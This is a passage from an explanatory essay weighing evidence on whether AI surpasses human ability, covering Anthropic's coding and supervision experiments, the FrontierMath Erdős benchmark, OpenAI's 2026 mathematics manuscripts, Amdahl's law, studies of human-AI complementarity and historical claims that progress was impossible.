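The comparison with people is uneven, however. Anthropic doesn't report what a person could achieve in a month, or how many people the human figure is based on. A specialist who kept adding improvements might get much further than a 4-fold speedup, since gains of this kind multiply, so the test doesn't show that Claude has surpassed the best people can do. But if the correctness checks were sound, it does show that the 4-fold speedup a skilled person reaches in a working day is far below what is possible, since the code could still be made 13 times faster.

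Another Anthropic experiment, on whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, had a measurable ceiling. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, AI systems that work through a task without step-by-step instructions, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor had been a score of 60 and the ceiling 80, the people would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

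The agents had roughly ten times as much working time as the researchers, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells, so a method can score close to the maximum on a measurable task without doing as well on the wider problem it represents.

### Why solving an open problem is different evidence

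Most tests use questions whose answers are already known. A model can do well because its training data contained those answers, and even a perfect score shows only that its answers match those of the people who wrote the answer key. An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so a correct solution goes beyond the best observed performance.

First Proof tested AI models on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published, so the models could not have memorised the proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in the project's second round, AI solutions to seven of the ten received at least one passing grade from human referees. The project did not test whether models could solve problems that no person had solved.

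Some problems remain open only because few people have tried them. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Many of the ones AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. A problem that many experts have attempted is much better evidence about the limits of human ability.

It can also be hard to know whether a problem is open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but doesn't show whether it could prove something new.

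Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies tend to announce their successes and not their failures, a problem the mathematician Terence Tao had pointed out. An announcement may look the same whether the system solved 10 problems out of 12 or 10 out of 4,000. The remedy is to choose the problems in advance, give every system the same budget and report every result.

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may be solved without a deep new idea, by a small change to an existing method. Such a solution would still be evidence about human limits, because it would mean that experts had overlooked something within their reach.

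### Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems

To run such a test, Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. He wanted the most interesting and difficult ones, which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, turned them into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős.

The models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The benchmark uses a separate program to confirm that the model has proved exactly the statement it received, without assuming the answer or changing a definition. A model can get credit for either proving or disproving one of Erdős's conjectures.

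Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports September results for five AI models on 68 mathematics problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300. It could use only mathematical software and an archive of 476,000 mathematics papers, with no internet access. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

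The full budget for 68 attempts is $20,400, so each solution cost about $10,000. The score also depends on where Epoch AI set the spending limit, since Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run but exceeded the limit by spending $405. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems in all, using more than $220,000 of computing. It solved two of the five in only one attempt out of three, so a single failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

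The conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 is probably the oldest on Bloom's website. Erdős came up with it in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best construction known had a largest number of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

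Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. The list includes every solution Epoch AI knew of, whether or not AI was involved, and many came from OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty, and a quarter of them were solved within about three months of his selection. The rise from two to 17 does not measure how much the models improved in two months, because OpenAI was not working within a $300 limit.

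The benchmark may also understate what models can do, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

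On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product OpenAI already sells.

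The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%), because one group can contain solutions to several problems and OpenAI left out results it thought unimportant. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt, but outsiders can't repeat the work. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model.

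OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says its own audit found the problems, but other accounts credit outside experts.

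By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve many open problems, but the exact number is still uncertain.

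It is also unclear how many of the problems mattered to mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, and that just one had been checked in Lean at the time.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians think it means. If someone accidentally formalizes an easier problem, the proof can pass every check without solving the original.

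Another risk is that the proof a computer has checked may not be the one that mathematicians read. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI announced in September that they can, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and released both a written proof and a Lean version, which a computer had checked. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks that the Lean version solves the problem.

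Credit for that result is disputed too. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking that the proof is correct doesn't show how much people contributed to it.

On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that is supposed to show that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Showing this is the first half of another Millennium Problem. OpenAI convened a committee of five physicists to check that the Lean version of the proof addressed the right problem, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied that it did. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet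 released.

The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of people with Balaban's skill and patience delayed the proof, rather than a limit of human intelligence. Witten doesn't know of a similar starting point for the second half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is a long way off.

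OpenAI also claimed in October to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on performance. Suppose you have a logical formula with 30 variables, each true or false, and want to know whether any combination of values makes the formula true. There are about a billion combinations, and each extra variable doubles that number. Some methods avoid trying every combination, but under the hypothesis, the running time of any method for formulas of a standard type must still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

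Computer scientists had long assumed this was true, and hundreds of papers depend on it. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a Lean version of its disproof, and that three experts in the field will lead an outside check. If the disproof holds, experts had believed in a limit that does not exist. This would not automatically produce faster programs, since the practical consequences need further work.

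### Why a 52-fold gain can become a 2-fold gain

Most projects include steps that AI hasn't made faster. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a software project takes ten days: five for writing code and five for deciding what to build, reviewing the code and releasing it. If writing the code becomes 52 times faster, as in Anthropic's test, it takes about 0.1 days instead of five. The whole project then takes about 5.1 days, a speed-up of about 1.96 times. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because the other work would still take five days.

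The table compares the person's 4-fold gain with the model's 52-fold gain for different shares of the work.

| Share of time that becomes faster | Overall gain if that part is 4 times faster | If it is 52 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 34 | 100 |

When only half the work on a project can be sped up, the model finishes the project little sooner than the person does, even though it is far faster at that half. The model's project finishes almost nine times as quickly as the person's when 99% of the work can be sped up. The benefit of AI therefore depends at least as much on how much of the work it can speed up as on how fast it does that work.

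Anthropic says that its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. In the ten-day project, doubling the speed of everything except writing would raise the overall gain from 1.96 to about 3.9. AI can do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on its website, claude.ai.

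The amount of code people write is a poor guide to how much useful software they produce. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic suspects that even this is too high, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Neither figure measures how much software reached users or how much they valued it.

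Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before. Writing code faster can create more work for reviewers, in which case the formula overestimates the speedup. AI can also do work that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed, so it gained more reliable software rather than saving four years of labour.

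AI can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to write and check the Lean version. Weeks later, experts were still working out how the proof related to the paper. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need almost 14 years to read the 722 October manuscripts. Some are especially hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

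Whether people need to understand a proof depends on what they want from it. An engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true can use the result as soon as a computer has checked the proof, but a mathematician who wants to apply the method to other problems has to understand it first. AI might help by writing clearer explanations, but a computer can't check the clarity of an explanation the way it checks a proof.

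In other fields the slow part is physical. Anthropic points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, even with more intelligence. If developing a drug takes one year of calculation and nine years of trials, eliminating the calculation makes the whole process only about 11% faster.

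## When a person adds to what a machine achieves

A human-AI system is one or more people working with AI on a task. The system shows complementarity if the joint result is better than what either the person or the AI achieves alone. In most experiments so far, AI has helped people do better, but on average the combination has done worse than the better of the two working alone. The exceptions are mostly cases where people have knowledge that the AI lacks and the method of combining answers uses it.

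### People with AI as the unit of comparison

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, so AI is not more intelligent than people who also have AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this claim is "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. It adds that AI can use tools too.

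The critic is right that this comparison can't show whether the person contributes anything. A taxi dispatcher who reads out a program's estimates is exactly as accurate as the program, even if she knows nothing about traffic. To measure her contribution, the firm has to compare her accuracy when she uses the program with the accuracy of the program alone.

A person can always match the machine by deferring to it, as Narayanan and Kapoor think a chess player should. But people often don't defer, and then they may do worse than the machine would have done alone.

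Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is still useful for questions about safety. Whether defenders can stop a dangerous AI system depends on what they and their own AI can do together, regardless of which one supplies the skill. The comparison assumes, however, that the defenders' AI is reliable and about as good as the system they face.

### What a perfect choice between two answers could achieve

Suppose a doctor and an AI each examine 100 scans and say whether there is a tumour. The doctor is right about 80 scans and the AI about 90. How well they could do together depends on whether they make mistakes on the same scans.

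| Scans out of 100 | If their errors are independent | If the AI fails only where the doctor also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the AI is right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the doctor is right | 8 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Best possible joint score | 98 | 90 |

If an AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly, how much the doctor can add depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the doctor will be right on about eight of the ten scans the AI gets wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would get about 98 right. If the doctor also gets those ten scans wrong, the best possible score is 90 and the doctor adds nothing.

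The figure of 98 is too high because it includes lucky guesses. A coin toss would give the right answer for about five of the AI's ten mistakes, so the same arithmetic would give the AI and a coin a score of 95. Nobody could achieve that score, because nothing about the coin shows when it is right.

In *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, Gao (2025) uses a simple model to show how a person's contribution changes as AI improves. Suppose a student can solve the easier half of a set of problems. An AI can attempt the easiest three quarters but gets only half of those right, so it solves 37.5% of the set alone. If the student also solves everything she can, they reach 62.5% together, so she adds 25 percentage points. If the AI becomes 99% reliable on the problems it attempts, it solves about 74.3% alone and 74.8% with her. With the same ability, she now adds only half a point. A student who could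 solve the easiest seven eighths would still add more than 13 points, because some of the problems she can solve are beyond the AI. Gao also warns that students have less reason to learn what an AI already does well, so better AI may leave people with less to add.

### Why choosing well is difficult

In the example with independent errors, the doctor and the AI disagree about 26 scans, and the AI is right about 18 of them. Always siding with the AI gives a joint score of 90, and tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives 85. Each time the doctor overrules the AI, the joint score rises by one if she is right and falls by one if she is wrong, so she must be right more than half the time to beat the AI's score. But she is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or 31%. She can improve on the AI only by recognising the cases in which she has an unusually good reason to disagree.

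A person finds it harder to add to what an AI achieves as the AI improves. Suppose an AI reads 99 scans in 100 correctly, a doctor reads about 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right only about one time in 26.

If a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, someone who knows only those figures can do no better than to side with the AI every time. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a general proof that rules based only on overall accuracy usually can't produce complementarity, where the two together outperform either alone. Their own analysis shows that complementarity depends on whether the person or the AI can identify and correct the other's errors in particular cases. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI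 less often because it is so much better than they are.

AI advice can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians corrected some of their mistakes with an AI's help, especially on extremely rare diseases, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

One way to avoid this is to have the doctor and the AI answer separately, and ask a second doctor only when they disagree. If the second doctor is also right 80% of the time and all the errors are independent, she settles about 21 of the 26 disagreements correctly, and the joint score rises to about 93. But if she makes the same mistakes as the first doctor, she always agrees with him and the score falls to 80. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments can give better results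 than showing people the AI's advice.

### What experiments up to 2023 found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known review of the evidence. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each difference into Hedges' g, which measures it in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the better of the two averaged 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average 67.7. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is demanding, because an employer may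 not know in advance which will do better.

When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

In one experiment, an AI classified birds in photographs correctly 73% of the time and people did so 81% of the time, but together they reached 90%. In the same experiment, the AI was also right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Together they scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

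In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but Vaccaro and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis they did not test.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better. This gain was not statistically significant, since it rested on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that some parts of creative work suit people and others suit AI. For example, a person may come up with the idea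 for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details.

### Results with newer models

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers collected up to October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the loss may not have grown, but it persists with more capable models.

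Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't show whether the person adds anything. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work themselves.

People and AI together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. The researchers caution that this result is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

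Two trials of medical diagnosis show how much results can depend on the way people work with AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

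*From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and an AI first assessed each case independently. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, 82% when they saw it afterwards, and 75% when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with its help. The procedure brought the clinicians closer to the AI's level, but there is no sign that they exceeded it.

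A small study of writing had a more encouraging result. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians wrote explanations about end-of-life care for imaginary intensive-care patients. Raters preferred AI drafts revised by physicians over texts written by physicians alone or by the AI alone. On a five-point scale, the revised drafts scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' own texts for empathy but only 0.3 points higher for medical validity. The study doesn't show whether real families would have understood the explanations better.

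### When pooling answers cannot help

The doctor and the AI may be neither independent nor wrong about exactly the same scans. Error correlation, written ρ, measures where they fall between these cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If a doctor is wrong in 20% of cases and an AI in 10%, both are wrong in a fraction 0.02 + 0.12ρ of cases, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong in 5% of cases, so choosing the correct answer whenever either has it gives 95% accuracy. At a correlation of 0.67, both are wrong in 10% of cases. The AI then fails only where the doctor does, so the best possible accuracy is 90%, the same as the AI's alone.

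The formula comes from *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). They argue that complementarity is impossible above a certain error correlation, even for a rule that uses how confident the person and the AI are. When their errors are highly correlated, the person and the AI disagree mostly when both are nearly guessing, so their confidence does little to help choose between their answers.

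They tested this on 4,000 pairs, each a person and an AI model that had sorted the same images into 16 categories. Pairs with a correlation below the predicted threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. The threshold for these images was about 0.2, so even a modest tendency to fail on the same images prevented a gain.

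Applying Guo and colleagues' simplest formula for the threshold to other tasks would be a mistake. For yes-or-no questions and two equally accurate judges who do little better than chance, it gives a threshold of about 0.5. For the doctor and the AI in the example, it gives 3.1, but the threshold is a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say that for more accurate judges the threshold also depends on how well each judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

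The result also applies only to combining fixed answers. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the doctor thinks it is pneumonia and an AI suggests heart failure. No rule for choosing between those two answers can produce the correct diagnosis. But if the doctor asks the AI what would explain a particular symptom, they may identify the clot together. Guo and colleagues exclude such discussions, so their limit does not apply to all collaboration between people and AI.

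Groups of people share errors too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who diagnosed cancer without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% of the time by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised accuracy to 75.6%. Participants who had AI help while they worked made mistakes that were less alike and gained more from voting, so AI doesn't always make people's errors more similar.

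### Crowdfunded ventures and the value of a second opinion

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a case in which a person's judgment made the result worse. AI models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees used the same standard summaries to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. The projects were still raising funds, so nobody could know the outcomes.

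The researchers measured how closely each predicted ranking matched the final one, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The best model scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. When they combined those two rankings, the score was 0.67, better than the investor's but worse than the model's, which they call an "augmentation trap".

Equal weighting explains part of the loss, since the weaker ranking counted for as much as the stronger one. But better weights would probably not have helped much. If two rankings have scores of r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r with each other, their average scores roughly:

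(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r)

Individual scores of 0.74 and 0.45 and a combined score of 0.67 imply that r is about 0.58. With that much overlap, even the best weights would produce a combined score of about 0.74, the same as the model's alone. The investor evidently knew very little about these projects that the model's ranking did not already reflect.

In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), Csaszar says that performance decreases "if you include a human in the mix". That is true of the rankings in this study, but the researchers combined them afterwards and did not test people who worked with a model while making their predictions. Thirty projects is also a small sample, and the researchers picked the best of about 20 models after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates how good that model was.

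How well the managers did also depends on the measure. Their combined ranking scored only 0.19, but the five projects they rated highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The managers ranked the projects poorly overall but were much better at picking the few that raised the most, which is what an investor usually cares about.

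An earlier study, *The Role of Soft Information in Crowdfunding*, found that human ratings of live Kickstarter campaigns predicted success better than a machine did. It attributed this to cues that people could pick up but that were missing from the machine's structured data. Language models can now read a project's description, which may have removed much of that advantage. But the 2026 study gave everyone the same summaries, so it couldn't test whether the full campaign pages would have helped people.

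In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses that physicians made for 2,133 written medical cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding physicians raised accuracy even when all five models were already in the group.

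The physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the models, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. If a model misses 34 diagnoses in 100 and a physician names 30% of those, the physician adds about ten correct diagnoses.

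The method of combining answers used this without anyone having to decide whom to trust. A diagnosis got full credit if a physician or model ranked it first, half if second, a third if third, and so on, and more accurate sources had more weight. Suppose a model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, a physician ranks the clot first and doesn't mention pneumonia, and both have equal weight. The clot gets 1.5 points and pneumonia gets 1, so the clot ranks first. Agreement is good evidence here because there are many possible wrong diagnoses, and two sources that make different kinds of mistakes will rarely choose the same one. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

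The models in this study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, which leaves physicians fewer chances to help. How much physicians can add also depends on how often they can name the diagnoses that newer models miss, and researchers would have to repeat the study with those models to find out.

### Contributions that accuracy scores leave out

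Someone has to choose a question before the accuracy of the answer can be measured. In the Kickstarter study, researchers asked which project would raise the most money. An investor might care more about which company will survive for ten years, and a charity about which product will help disabled people. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in settings like theirs, people may contribute most before and after the prediction, by asking the right question, gathering information and acting on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI, because stating exactly what one wants is surprisingly hard.

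AI can also help a client choose goals, for instance by pointing out that two of them conflict. But giving better advice doesn't give AI the right to decide what the client should want. People may therefore keep this role even if they don't make the answers more accurate.

People may also have information that the machine doesn't. Campagner and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. An accurate formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can make a better prediction. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* describes experts who add their own knowledge to an AI's forecast. Weather forecasters do the same when they correct a model because they know an instrument is faulty.

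Many experiments give the person and the AI identical information, which excludes anything a person contributes by knowing something the AI doesn't. This is fair for comparing their judgment, but it may understate what a person adds at work. A taxi driver who phones in to report a blocked road improves the firm's estimates, even if the software is better at working out the delay. The driver's report stops adding anything once the firm gets the same information from another source, such as a road sensor.

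Somebody also has to take responsibility for the result. A patient may want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for a mistake, and the law may require one. Having a doctor responsible can be worth some loss of accuracy. If an AI alone would diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly and a doctor using the AI would diagnose 85 correctly, a hospital that gives the doctor the final say accepts five more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

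The hospital gains little from a doctor who approves whatever the AI suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person has to approve every decision, the approval often becomes a formality. They put more trust in audits and in monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong. A doctor who reviews a sample of the AI's diagnoses each week, and has the authority to stop its use, can take responsibility for how well it works without overruling it on cases where she is more likely than the AI to be wrong.

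## How to judge a claim that a large gain is impossible

Nobody has derived a limit on how accurate political forecasts can be or how persuasive a conversation can be, so people who say large gains are impossible in those fields argue mainly from results so far. Some claims of impossibility have held for centuries, while others failed within weeks. Whether a claim holds usually depends on exactly what it rules out and what it assumes.

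### Three claims that people confuse

Suppose the best dispatcher at the taxi firm has estimated 90 rides in 100 correctly for ten years, and the manager says that this record is unbeatable. He may mean any of three things:

- No one has beaten 90.
- No one can beat 90 with present methods, which at this firm are a map, a telephone and experience.
- Nothing could beat 90 with the information available when the caller rings.

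The manager needs only complete records to show that no one has beaten 90, but even those can be hard to get. For example, the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 appeared to solve in 2025 were listed as open only because Bloom had missed the published solutions.

Someone who claims that present methods can't beat 90 has to explain why each of them falls short and why no combination would do better. That limit could hold for years, until someone invents a new method that exceeds it.

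A claim that nothing could beat 90 needs an argument that covers every method, including those nobody has thought of. That argument has to come from mathematics, a law of nature, or a direct measurement of how random the outcome is, such as replaying a game many times from the same position. Failed attempts can't provide it, however many there are, because each used a particular method.

### Limits that held

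For centuries inventors designed wheels that were supposed to turn forever and do useful work, often with weights that swung outwards on one side to keep that side heavier. Lifting a kilogram by a metre takes 9.8 joules, and the kilogram releases at most 9.8 joules when it falls back. However the inventor arranges the weights, each has to rise as far as it fell, so the wheel gains nothing. The law of conservation of energy applies to every design, so a physicist can reject a new one without finding its flaw.

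The ancient Greeks looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. Dividing an angle of 60° would produce an angle of 20°, whose cosine x satisfies the equation:

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

Each step with ruler and compass can only add, subtract, multiply, divide or take a square root of lengths already drawn. Square roots lead to equations of degree 2, 4, 8 and so on. This equation has degree 3 and doesn't break down into simpler ones, so no sequence of steps can construct x.

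Wantzel proved that no construction using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle. His proof doesn't cover other tools, and Greek mathematicians already knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that had two marks on it.

In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion and for trisecting an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge. Wantzel had not yet proved that such a trisection is impossible, and no one had a general law of conservation of energy. The Academy was right about both, but it relied on a long record of failed attempts to judge trisection.

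The American mathematician Claude Shannon derived a limit of more practical use in 1948. Suppose a noisy line flips 11 of every 100 binary digits at random. If the sender repeats each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 11% to 3.4%. With five repetitions it falls to 1.1%, but the message takes five times as long to send. Almost perfect communication seemed bound to be extremely slow.

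Shannon proved otherwise. If the line flips a fraction p of the digits, its capacity, as a share of its full speed, is:

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.11, C is 0.5. With a good enough code, a sender can therefore transmit with as few errors as she likes at any rate below half the line's full speed, but no code can achieve this at higher rates.

Shannon's proof didn't supply a practical code, and for decades engineers had to use roughly twice the signal power it showed was necessary. In 1993 French engineers presented turbo codes, which needed less than 20% more power than the minimum. Later codes came closer, and none has passed the limit. An engineer in 1990 would have been wrong to treat the best existing codes as the limit, or to hope to beat Shannon's figure. Shannon's theory let engineers calculate how much they could still gain from better codes.

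### Newcomb's argument against flying machines

In September 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine, that an aerial vehicle able to carry even one person from place to place would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

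Newcomb went further in a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), writing that "no possible combination" of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as anything in physics could be. Most of the chapter came from a magazine article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers first flew. By the time the book appeared, they had flown 24 miles without landing, though few people knew it.

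The law about size is correct, but only if the larger machine is an exact copy of the smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could avoid the problem by changing the design. Newcomb agreed that he was comparing only machines built on the same model, but still drew a conclusion about every possible machine.

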